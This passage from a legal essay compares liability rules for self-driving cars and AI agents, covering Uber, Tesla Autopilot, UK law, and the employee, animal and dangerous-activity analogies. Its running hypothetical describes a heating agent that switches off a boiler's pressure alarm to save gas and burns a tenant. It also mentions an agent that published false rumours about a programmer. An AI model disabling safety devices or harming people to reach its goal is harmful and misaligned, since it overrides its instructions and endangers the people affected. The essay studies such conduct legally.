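Mukherjee and Chang see a risk that blame will fall on the nearest person, however little control that person had. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Vasquez is an imperfect example, since watching the road was her job and she could have braked. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person as the last safeguard, and gave her little to do for hours at a time. Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, which is hard to find in a company's design decisions. Tort law has no such general requirement,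 and Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death.

### A jury divides the blame for an Autopilot crash

*Benavides v. Tesla* did reach a verdict. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

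McGee admitted that it was his job to look out for stop signs and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. Tesla therefore argued that he alone had caused it. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected that argument before trial in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). She held that an injury can have several substantial causes and that a jury could find Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent.

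The plaintiffs had good evidence for this. Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it on two-lane country roads like this one. In the three months McGee had owned the car, the system had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got around a lockout by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. On the day of the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but gave no audible warning and did not brake.

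In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the Expert Institute, a company that supplies expert witnesses. Tesla owed only its own share of that, plus $200 million in punitive damages:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) + $200 million = $242.57 million

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the net compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If "net compensation" means Tesla's share, the limit would be about $128 million.

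Business groups supported Tesla too. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering some safety technology without offering more. It warns that cars that brake for hazards outside their lane may also brake for hazards that don't exist, and get hit from behind.

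That is a strong reply to the claim that the car should have braked, but a weaker one to the claim that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. The plaintiffs' experts testified that Cadillac already did this with its system, and Tesla had told drivers to use Autopilot only on such roads. Causation is hard to prove for this second claim, because a restriction would not have stopped McGee from speeding or dropping his phone, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have crashed without Autopilot. The jury had to believe that he would have paid more attention if he had known he was driving unaided.

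Being bystanders also helped the plaintiffs. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that under most states' rules, a driver 67% at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla.

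*Benavides* suggests that with driver assistance, both comparisons can apply to the same crash, with the user liable for conduct and the maker for design. The same could happen with an agent that asks for approval. Suppose the vendor's records show that for three months, the property manager's employees have approved every request within a second. The tenant could accuse the manager of careless supervision and the vendor of continuing to rely on a safeguard it knew had failed.

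### Who is the driver when nobody drives?

Full automation removes the human driver, so somebody has to decide who takes the driver's place in law. Google was designing a car without a steering wheel or pedals, but federal equipment standards refer to a driver throughout. In February 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency, replied to a letter from Google that it would treat the company's self-driving system as the driver when it interpreted those standards.

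The letter dealt with equipment and did not make anyone liable for a crash. According to *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018), NHTSA urged the states to consider how to allocate liability and who should have to buy insurance.

Florida's law generally treats the automated driving system as the operator whenever it is engaged. Texas instead names the system's owner, but only for deciding whether the vehicle has obeyed traffic laws. Florida's approach makes it clear that a passenger is not driving, but victims still need a rule that makes a company responsible for the software's driving. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) cites the engineer Philip Koopman's view that state laws differ largely because manufacturers lobbied to limit their liability.

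### Britain pays the victim first

The United Kingdom handles compensation and responsibility for driving in separate laws. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

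*Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that the insurer can refuse or limit payment if the accident resulted from unauthorised software changes or failure to install a required update. This exception applies to claims by people insured under the policy, so an injured pedestrian still gets paid, and the insurer can pursue the person who made the change or neglected the update.

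This arrangement leaves the technical argument to two companies that can afford experts. But an insurer may still struggle to recover its money from a software developer, because British product-liability law dates from 1987 and does not clearly cover software. If the insurer fails, motorists would bear the cost through their premiums, and the developer would have less reason to prevent the next accident.

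The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with regulation and criminal responsibility. It divides the driver's traditional role among three parties:

| Role | Who fills it | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the carmaker or software developer | Answers to the regulator for how the car drives |
| User-in-charge | A person in the car who could take control | Must take over when the car properly asks |
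| Licensed operator | A company running journeys with no user-in-charge | Oversees the journey and deals with problems such as breakdowns |

The user-in-charge, a role proposed by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The immunity does not cover other duties, such as having insurance, and it ends if the person ignores a valid request to take over. Regulators can fine the authorised entity or withdraw the car's authorisation. The Act also requires the software to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

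The European expert group of 2019 wanted legislators to name a responsible operator before accidents happen, and Britain has now done this for cars. How well it works is still unknown. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027.

### The computer driver

Koopman and the law professor William Widen would generalise the theory in Nilsson's complaint. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". If the software drove in a way that would be negligent for a person, the victim could bring a negligence claim against the manufacturer. The software would count as a driver only for judging its conduct, and the manufacturer would have to pay.

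*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) defines the standard as that of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. This is stricter than a standard based on the average driver, who is sometimes tired or distracted. The manufacturer can still argue that the victim was partly at fault.

Widen and Koopman's main argument concerns the cost of proving a claim. Suppose a self-driving car hits another car from behind and causes $30,000 of injuries and damage, while an expert analysis of its software would cost $200,000. No sensible lawyer would bring a product liability claim over the software's design. A negligence claim would need only the evidence used in any other collision, such as photographs, witnesses and the rules of the road. Koopman (2023) proposes, in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, keeping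 product liability for its usual role and using negligence for everyday crashes. Widen and Koopman add that their category would preserve the American system, in which the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers.

In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023) also propose rules for cars that share the driving with a person. For a set period after the software asks for help, the person could not be at fault. When a person has to supervise the software, the car would have to monitor their attention effectively, and the person would have to intervene once they reasonably should know they need to. Widen and Koopman want these rules to be clear so that manufacturers cannot use the complexity of shared driving to escape liability.

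A Missouri bill would have made companies liable for both product defects and negligent operation. Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* objects that judges can probably adapt existing law, which nobody has shown to be inadequate. But judges get few chances to adapt the law when cases settle, as Nilsson's did, and drivers injured in minor crashes may never find a lawyer willing to test a new theory.

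The human standard also has a weakness, because software can meet it and still cause a crash it could have avoided. Software with radar and laser sensors may detect a pedestrian in the dark whom no human could have seen. If it fails to brake, it has driven no worse than a careful person, so the victim would have to rely on product liability.

### Judging the whole fleet

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2017 article, New York University law professor Mark Geistfeld argued for relying on product liability. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so he would treat the software's overall record as better evidence of its design than a single crash. Unlike a human driver's mistake, which may come from carelessness that day, the fleet's mistakes come from one design that may have prevented many other crashes.

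Under Geistfeld's proposal, a manufacturer would meet its duty over the design of the driving software if testing before sale showed that the software caused no more than half as many crashes as human drivers. The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk. If it did both, it would not be liable for a crash in which the software worked as designed, but it would remain strictly liable for malfunctions such as programming errors and, in most cases, for hacking. He wanted federal regulators to adopt these requirements so that manufacturers would not face different standards in each state.

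Under a safe harbour based on a fleet's total crashes, manufacturers would know in advance what they had to achieve, and could sell a much safer car without paying for every crash that remained. But a fleet might be excellent on motorways and poor at noticing motorcyclists, and its overall record could hide that weakness. The ordinary test of a reasonable alternative design would let an injured motorcyclist argue that a cheap change might have fixed the problem, while the safe harbour could take that argument away.

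Walker Smith, another scholar of automated driving, also thinks product liability is probably adequate, although imperfect. He expects fewer crashes overall, but he expects a larger share of them to involve product claims as driving decisions pass from people to the companies that design the software.

### Making manufacturers pay without fault

Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin think neither form of liability will suit roads on which most cars drive themselves. In Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, which summarizes their position, they argue that driver negligence will become a minor cause of accidents and that the law should replace tort claims with a system that compensates people and promotes safety more effectively. They compare the change to workers' compensation, which replaced most negligence claims against employers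 a century ago.

Under the full proposal, manufacturers of highly automated vehicles would finance a fund that paid for injuries arising from those vehicles' operation. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, but they would give up the right to sue the manufacturer, and the fund would limit payments for pain and suffering. The system would begin only once about a quarter of registered vehicles were highly automated.

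Kyle Logue makes a related argument in an article for the Cato Institute. If liability depends on fault, manufacturers may spend too much on safety because they expect courts to demand too much, or too little because courts defer to industry custom. Making manufacturers pay for all crashes would avoid both problems, since they would weigh the cost of each precaution directly against the injuries it prevented.

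Manufacturers would owe very different amounts under these proposals. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers cause 200 injury crashes and a self-driving fleet causes 100, and that each crash costs $100,000. A careful human would have avoided 20 of the fleet's crashes, including 5 that resulted from programming errors.

| Proposal | Crashes the manufacturer pays for | Manufacturer's cost |
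|---|---|---|
| Widen and Koopman | 20 | $2 million |
| Geistfeld | 5 | $500,000 |
| Abraham and Rabin | 100 | $10 million, before limits on awards |

The crashes cost society $10 million in each case, and the proposals differ over how much of that victims and their own insurers must bear. Abraham and Rabin's system gives the manufacturer the strongest reason to reduce the total. It could also make self-driving cars look more expensive than they are. Human drivers would cause $20 million of harm over the same distance but would pay only for the part that resulted from negligence. If that part were less than $10 million, the safer cars would have the higher liability costs. Delaying the system until automated cars are common would reduce this problem but not remove it.

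### Nilsson's crash under each proposal

The two accounts of Nilsson's crash show how the proposals would have treated the same victim if each had been law at the time and GM had already tested its software and met Geistfeld's standard.

| Proposal | If Nilsson's account is right | If GM's account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Widen and Koopman | GM pays, because a careful driver would not have moved back into his path | GM pays nothing, or a reduced sum if both sides drove badly |
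| Geistfeld | GM pays only if the software malfunctioned or Nilsson can prove another defect | GM pays nothing unless a defect contributed |
| Abraham and Rabin | The manufacturers' fund pays | The manufacturers' fund pays |

Widen and Koopman's approach depends most on whose account the court believes. That suits a traffic collision, where camera footage and sensor records may show whose account is right. Under Geistfeld's approach, Nilsson could prove that the car veered into him and still lose. That would be hard to explain to an injured motorcyclist, even if the fleet had saved many others.

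### What roads have that agents lack

All of these arrangements rely on things that roads had before self-driving cars, including a shared standard of good driving. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) notes that rules 170 to 183 of Britain's Highway Code, which deal with junctions, partly describe how a driver should take care around pedestrians. A court can compare software's driving with those rules without asking how the software works.

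Some agents do work that, like driving, can be compared with what a careful person would do. A careful heating engineer would not turn off a pressure alarm to save gas, so a court could judge the boiler agent as Widen and Koopman would judge a computer driver. The tenant would then not have to propose a better design. The standard is much less clear for an agent asked to "make money online" or to get somebody into a full fitness class, because people do those tasks in many ways and few professions have written rules for them.

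Driving is also a bounded task. Even in complicated traffic, a car can only steer, accelerate, brake and signal, and testers can count its crashes per mile. Geistfeld's approach needs a measure like that. The heating vendor could count accidents per building per year, but serious accidents are so rare that it would need a lot of data. At the rate of 0.1% assumed earlier, 1,000 buildings would produce one accident a year on average. If an agent halved the rate, they would average one every two years, so a single year without an accident would not show that the agent was safer. With 20,000 buildings, the vendor could expect 10 accidents a year instead of 20, and would soon see the difference. The laboratory would find it even harder to measure its model's safety, because the model also writes contracts and books flights, and no single unit covers all of that work.

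Registration gives the victim of a car accident somebody to sue, because a number plate connects the car to its keeper and, in many countries, to an insurer. When an agent takes somebody's place in a fitness class, the victim may not know that an agent was involved, let alone who was using it. Compulsory insurance makes sure that money is available to compensate victims. Britain could require motor insurers to pay first because nearly every car already had a policy, and German keepers' strict liability also relies on widespread insurance. An agent's deployer usually has no legal duty to insure against harm the agent causes.

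Legislators could create some of these conditions for dangerous, well-defined tasks. A law could require one company to register as responsible for any agent that controls boilers, much as the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for a car. That company would also have to carry insurance. The vendor would be the natural candidate because it chooses the model and builds the controls. A general-purpose agent would be harder to register because nobody could say in advance which tasks the registration should cover.

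### Interface's five levels of agent autonomy

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper from the European think tank Interface, tries to extend the British approach to AI agents in general. It proposes five levels of autonomy, based on how broad an agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside systems. At levels 1 and 2, an agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user would keep most of the liability. At level 5, an agent decides and acts with little human involvement, and most of the liability would move to the companies that built it.

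The levels are meant to help courts decide what care to expect from each party. Interface also suggests that level 5 agents might be dangerous enough to justify strict liability, and that level 4 agents might be too if they lacked safeguards such as approvals for transactions. It expects that strict liability would lead companies to build agents that are easier for people to supervise.

The principle that liability should follow control is sensible, but the scheme leaves much undecided. Interface says in its summary that responsibility starts to move towards developers and integrators at level 3, but in its main text it expects users to remain liable through level 3. The criteria can also conflict. The boiler agent had a narrow task, which suggests a low level, but it decided when and how to act without supervision, which suggests a high one. Interface acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable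 way to measure an agent's autonomy in realistic conditions.

The scheme also groups the laboratory and the vendor as developers. This would help the tenant, because Interface would often make the two jointly responsible, but it would not settle how they should split the damages. The scheme puts the property manager in the other group, with the employee who typed the instruction.

A more serious problem is that the deployer partly decides how autonomous an agent is. If the property manager requires approvals, the agent might be at level 3, but without them the same agent might be at level 4. A rule that simply reduced liability as control fell would reward the manager for dropping the approvals. Interface recognises this danger and says users should still have to choose and oversee agents carefully. That is reasonable, but the tenant's claim against the manager would then depend on ordinary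 negligence, with the agent's level as one piece of evidence.

Interface also points out that British regulators must authorise a self-driving car before it can use the roads. A passenger can rely on that approval, while the property manager has to judge the agent for itself from whatever information the vendor provides.

Vendors could also exploit the levels by adding an approval button, which might move an agent from level 4 to level 3 and shift liability to the customer, even if the vendor knew that nobody read the requests. Vasquez and McGee were both supposed to be supervising, but neither was looking at the road. Widen and Koopman's rule on monitoring suggests that a vendor should be able to rely on human approval only if it has an effective way to check that the person is paying attention.

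## Rival comparisons: employee, animal and dangerous activity

A property manager that tells an agent to use less gas, and lets it decide how, acts more like an employer than a driver. Some lawyers therefore compare agents to employees, animals, or dangerous activities such as blasting, rather than to cars or car parts. Under each of these comparisons, a company can owe damages even if it was not careless itself.

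### The agent as an employee

If a human caretaker had switched off the alarm to save gas, the tenant could sue the property manager without showing that it had trained or supervised him badly. She would have to prove that he was negligent and was acting within the scope of his employment. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law on people who act for others, defines that scope broadly to include the work an employer assigns and other conduct under the employer's control. An employee acts outside it when he follows an independent course of conduct that he does not intend to serve the employer at all. A rule against touching alarms would not normally protect the manager, because a caretaker who broke it to save gas would still be trying to do his job.

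Lior argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) that the same rule should apply to AI. Because an AI system is "judgment-proof", with no money to pay damages, the law should hold its principal liable, meaning the person on whose behalf it acts. The principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, while the victim can do little to protect herself. Lior borrows an illustration from the law professor Jack Balkin, in which a rabbi has to pay when the golem he controls, a clay servant from Jewish legend, hurts somebody.

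Lior also thinks that the other comparisons reduce to this one, because a court that calls an AI system a product or an animal still ends up looking for the human in control. That is true, but each comparison requires the victim to prove different things about that human or the system, and those differences determine the outcome of cases.

The employee comparison would help the tenant a great deal, because she would not have to say what approvals the property manager should have required. The agent switched off the alarm to do the job it had been given, so the act falls within the scope of its work.

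The employer is harder to identify. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that developers, hosts and providers each control a different layer of an agent. A caretaker usually takes orders from one employer, but the boiler agent acts on the property manager's request and the vendor's standing instructions, and is also shaped by the laboratory's training. Lior accepts that an AI system may have several principals. The tenant would probably name the property manager first, because the agent was working on the manager's boiler and cutting the manager's bills.

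Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling people who act for others will work on AI agents. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail when an agent makes decisions that nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no employee could match. This weakens the argument that liability would make the property manager a better supervisor. But the manager could still respond to liability by restricting the agent's permissions or using it in fewer buildings.

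### Can software commit a wrong?

An employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee committed a wrong. If the caretaker drives carefully on company business and a child runs out in front of him, neither he nor his employer is liable. This is a problem for Lior's argument, because software owes no duty of care and so cannot breach one. O'Keefe et al. (2025) observe in *Law-Following AI* that the legal system "always aims its commands at human beings". Even laws that protect animals work by imposing duties on people. Taken literally, the employer rule would never make the property manager liable for what the AI agent does.

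One way round this is to judge the agent's behaviour by an objective standard. Negligence has never required a guilty mind, and people can be negligent even when they are doing their honest best. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should either ascribe intentions to AI or hold its conduct to objective standards. Like Schneier, they worry that companies could otherwise escape liability by using software. Under their approach, the people and companies behind the program would still be liable.

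Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) also focuses on what the computer did, but its aim is to encourage automation that prevents accidents. A supplier that could show its system was safer than a reasonable person would be liable only when the system acted negligently, instead of facing strict product liability. Once automation became practicable and safer, the computer would set the standard for people too. Widen and Koopman's "computer driver" applies a similar idea to cars.

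The objective standard makes the employee comparison workable, and the result is almost as strict as keeper liability. In the earlier example, the agent saved $2,500 of gas per building per year, while approvals cost $2,000 and still left $1,000 of expected injuries. Suppose $800 of that $1,000 comes from acts that would be careless in a heating engineer, such as switching off an alarm, and $200 from mistakes a careful engineer might also make, such as trusting a sensor that had just failed.

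| Rule for the property manager | Expected liability per year | Result of using the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $0 | $500 gain |
| Employee rule with an objective standard | $800 | $300 loss |
| Keeper liability | $1,000 | $500 loss |

A manager facing the employee rule would give up the agent, as it would under keeper liability. It would face the same rule if it employed a caretaker, though the rule may seem harsh on a company that took every sensible precaution. If the company were liable for the agent only when negligent, it would have a reason to replace the caretaker with software even if the software were no safer.

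The standard works less well when an agent's mistakes are unlike a person's. An agent might read 10,000 gauges more accurately than any engineer and then misread one that a child could have read. It would be careless if judged on that one reading, even though it was safer overall than the person it replaced. Abbott's proposal uses the agent's overall record to decide whether the supplier qualifies for the gentler rule, but uses the single act to decide whether the supplier must pay damages. The supplier of even a very safe system would therefore be liable for occasional blunders.

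In work published by the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, O'Keefe and his co-authors propose treating AI agents directly as "duty-bearing legal actors". Developers would design them to obey the law, even when their users want them to break it. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry most about the "AI henchman", an agent so loyal that it will commit crimes for its principal. If the boiler agent had a legal duty to take care of tenants, switching off the alarm would breach it, and the ordinary employer rule could apply without any fiction.

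The obvious objection is that a duty would not influence an agent as it influences a person, because an agent has no money to lose and cannot feel shame. The proposal relies instead on training, which might influence it. For the tenant's claim, however, the duty would add little to an objective standard, because under either one a court would have to decide what a careful agent should have done, and a company would pay. The proposal matters more before an accident, when it would give the laboratory a reason to train its models to refuse.

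### Intent without a mind

Some wrongs, such as fraud and many hacking offences, require intent. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper from the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, argues that this is less of an obstacle than it appears, because courts already infer people's intent from their behaviour and attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. The paper proposes treating AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law attributes to human principals, using its existing rules for employers and companies. Gervais and Nay think this would serve the practical purposes of legal personhood for AI without implying that a machine has moral standing.

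*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Jones Walker, proposes factors for courts to consider: how far the system went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how well anyone can explain its behaviour, and where it was working. Several of these would count against the boiler agent, which went well beyond "use less gas" and was controlling dangerous equipment. But even if a court found that the agent had intentionally disabled the alarm, that would not show that it had intended to burn anybody, so the tenant would do better to allege negligence. The factors are more useful to a victim like the customer who lost a place in a fitness class, because the alleged hacking was itself the wrong in that case.

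Statutes may also limit what courts can infer. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that American hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. To violate the main federal one, a person must "intentionally access" a computer. Courts can adapt judge-made tort rules more freely than they can read an agent's purposes into a criminal statute.

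Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, rejects the idea of an independent AI actor. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he compared agents to tools. Zweifel-Keegan quotes him as saying that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ferguson also said that when companies have described a system as escaping human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. Five days after the event, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI laboratories, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

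Ferguson is right that a company should not be able to blame its software, and California has written a similar principle into law. But the boiler case is difficult because nobody told the agent to switch off the alarm, and his description leaves that out. Calling the agent a tool also doesn't identify the right defendant. When a hammer injures a bystander, the person who swung it may be liable, or the maker may be if the head flew off. Ferguson's record suggests some sympathy for toolmakers. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose writing software could produce fake reviews. In Brinsa's summary, Ferguson thinks the provider of a tool with lawful uses is responsible only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law with it.

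### When the vendor is the agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent was a company rather than software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and had been rejected every time. He sued Workday for discrimination instead of the employers. Workday replied that it only supplied software and did not hire anybody.

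In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed much of the case to proceed. Federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. Lin held that Workday could be such an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had given it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. She distinguished that role from supplying software that merely applies the criteria an employer has set. In May 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

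The tenant could cite *Mobley* against a vendor that says it only sold a tool. If the vendor hosts the agent and the agent decides how to run the boiler, the vendor is arguably doing the property manager's work. But the wording of the discrimination statutes would not help her claim, and she could already sue the vendor for its own negligence.

The argument could also help the property manager. A company is generally not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, someone it pays for a result without controlling how they achieve it. If the vendor is a contractor, the manager can argue that the vendor alone is at fault. The tenant would then cite *Maloney v. Rath* to argue that the manager, like Rath, could not hand its safety duties to somebody else.

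### The agent as an animal

Under the traditional common-law rule, liability for an animal depends on whether it is wild or domestic. Someone who keeps a wild animal, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for injuries caused by its dangerous nature, even if they caged it securely. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. Otherwise the victim has to prove negligence. Many American states have changed the rule for dogs by statute, making the owner liable even for a first bite.

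An animal acts without instructions, owns nothing and owes nobody a duty of care. Liability for harm by animals therefore does not depend on whether the animal did anything wrong, which avoids the main difficulty with the employee comparison.

The traditional rule produces odd results when applied to the boiler. If heating agents count as domestic animals, the tenant would have to show that the property manager knew about this agent's habit and that the habit was unusual for such agents. Logs of it switching off an alarm in another of the manager's buildings would be enough to prove knowledge, if somebody had read them. Without an earlier incident, she would have to prove negligence instead. Showing that the habit is unusual also becomes harder as more agents disable safety devices. A court could solve that problem by treating all such agents as wild animals, which would make the property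 manager liable whatever precautions it had taken. The outcome therefore depends on how the law classifies the agent, a question that took centuries to settle for animals and is still open for software.

The animal comparison gives little basis for holding the vendor or the laboratory liable. A keeper is usually the person who has the animal, and selling a dog does not make a breeder liable for everything it does afterwards. The tenant would need product liability or negligence to hold the vendor or the laboratory liable.

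Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have developed the comparison into what they call the canine agentic framework. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether some person or organisation answers for them. The examples below come from an interview with Weinstock in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) and from Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

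| Class | Danger | Does somebody answer for it? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot; a New York City chatbot that wrongly told employers they could take workers' tips |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military AI; a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first |
| Fox | Low | No | An open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
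| Wolf | High | No | An agent with no traceable owner that empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet |

Under this scheme, the boiler agent counts as a pit bull because it can seriously injure people and has an obvious keeper. The scheme would call for closer regulation and would keep the companies behind the agent accountable. It does not specify whether the tenant must prove carelessness, or how the property manager and the vendor should share the damages, so it is more useful to a regulator deciding which systems need attention than to a judge deciding a case.

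The Harvard scheme also uses "wolf" differently from the traditional rule, under which someone who keeps a wolf in a private zoo is strictly liable for the harm it causes. In the Harvard scheme, a wolf is a system that no one is responsible for, so a rule about keepers cannot help its victims.

Some of the agents in these examples do have keepers, however. Farrar describes the break-in at Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI was running those agents and the victim could identify the company. Weinstock's example of a fox is an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code. *Acting with AI* reports that this agent had an operator, who had let it publish posts without reviewing them. Both cases look more like a tiger that has escaped from a circus, and still belongs to it, than an animal born in the wild.

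Weinstock gives better reasons to worry about true wolves. Agents may delegate work through thousands of layers until nobody can connect the harm to a person. Others may keep running long after their owners have forgotten them, like stray dogs. He suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent without a digital dog collar identifying its owner, and that a shop could let agents browse but not buy. These ideas are practical because a rule that makes the keeper pay doesn't help a victim who can't find the keeper.

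He also raises the possibility of letting AI systems sue and be sued, as corporations can. Shruti Rajagopalan disagrees in an article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. An ownerless agent has no such officeholder. If the law let people sue it without requiring it to hold assets or insurance, its victims could win in court and collect nothing.

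### The agent as a dangerous activity

American law makes some activities strictly liable because they remain dangerous even when people do them carefully. Blasting is the standard example. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

1. It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
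2. It is not in common use.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that the companies' own account of their models fits this description, because they say the models are getting better at hacking and safeguards will always be imperfect. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, would allow a victim to recover the full loss from either the company hosting a model or the company using it. Judges and juries would not have to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care required. He admits that the rule has traditionally covered injuries and property damage rather than stolen data or lost money, so victims of most hacks would need courts or state legislatures to extend it.

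The tenant doesn't have that problem, because steam burned her. She would have more trouble showing that the risk remains even with reasonable care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic and flammable chemical leaked from a tank car in a rail yard near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the federal appeals court, declined to hold the shipper strictly liable. He reasoned that careful handling and maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law already gave companies enough reason to take care. The vendor in the boiler case could make the same argument about the lock, which cuts the expected loss from $5,000 to $500. The lock's effectiveness is the tenant's best evidence of a defect, but it would weaken her claim that the activity was abnormally dangerous.

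Gabriel Weil avoids part of this difficulty by focusing on a different activity, the training and deployment of advanced AI systems. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat this activity as abnormally dangerous because nobody can reliably predict or control what the systems will do. Running a heating agent may become common, but only a few companies train frontier models. A lock on one boiler also doesn't make the same model safer in a hospital. On this view the laboratory would be strictly liable for the tenant's burns if they resulted from the unpredictability that makes the activity dangerous. That condition seems to be met if the model switched off an alarm to reach a goal.

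Weil is more concerned with disasters so large that no company could pay for them. Ordinary damages cannot deter those, since the company would be bankrupt or there would be nobody left to sue. He would have courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 million. If there is a 1% chance that the same flaw first causes an accident a court can deal with, the punitive damages in that accident would have to be

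$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

The laboratory would then face an expected cost of $10 million, equal to the risk it had created. The reasoning is economically sound, but a court would struggle to estimate any of these numbers. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. An extra $1 billion would be 200 times the tenant's $5 million loss.

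Calo's prediction that courts will refuse strict liability for socially useful technology has a precedent in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), where a steam boiler exploded at a New York paper mill and landed on a neighbour's property. The court refused to hold the people running it liable without proof of negligence. It reasoned that society needs factories and machinery and that everyone must accept some risk in return. In *Losee v. Clute*, decided the same year, it rejected a claim against the boiler's makers, who had no contract with the neighbour. *MacPherson v. Buick* later ended that protection for makers, but negligence remains the usual standard for the people who run ordinary machinery.

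The legal tests still allow the same reasoning today. The older Restatement (Second) lists an activity's value to the community among the factors a court should weigh. The newer version drops that factor, so a court following it would have less reason to excuse AI for being useful. But it still excludes activities in common use, and useful technology tends to become common. Calo's prediction is about what judges will do under existing law, so Porcaro's suggestion that state legislatures could act is a fair answer.

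### Choosing the rule by the type of interaction

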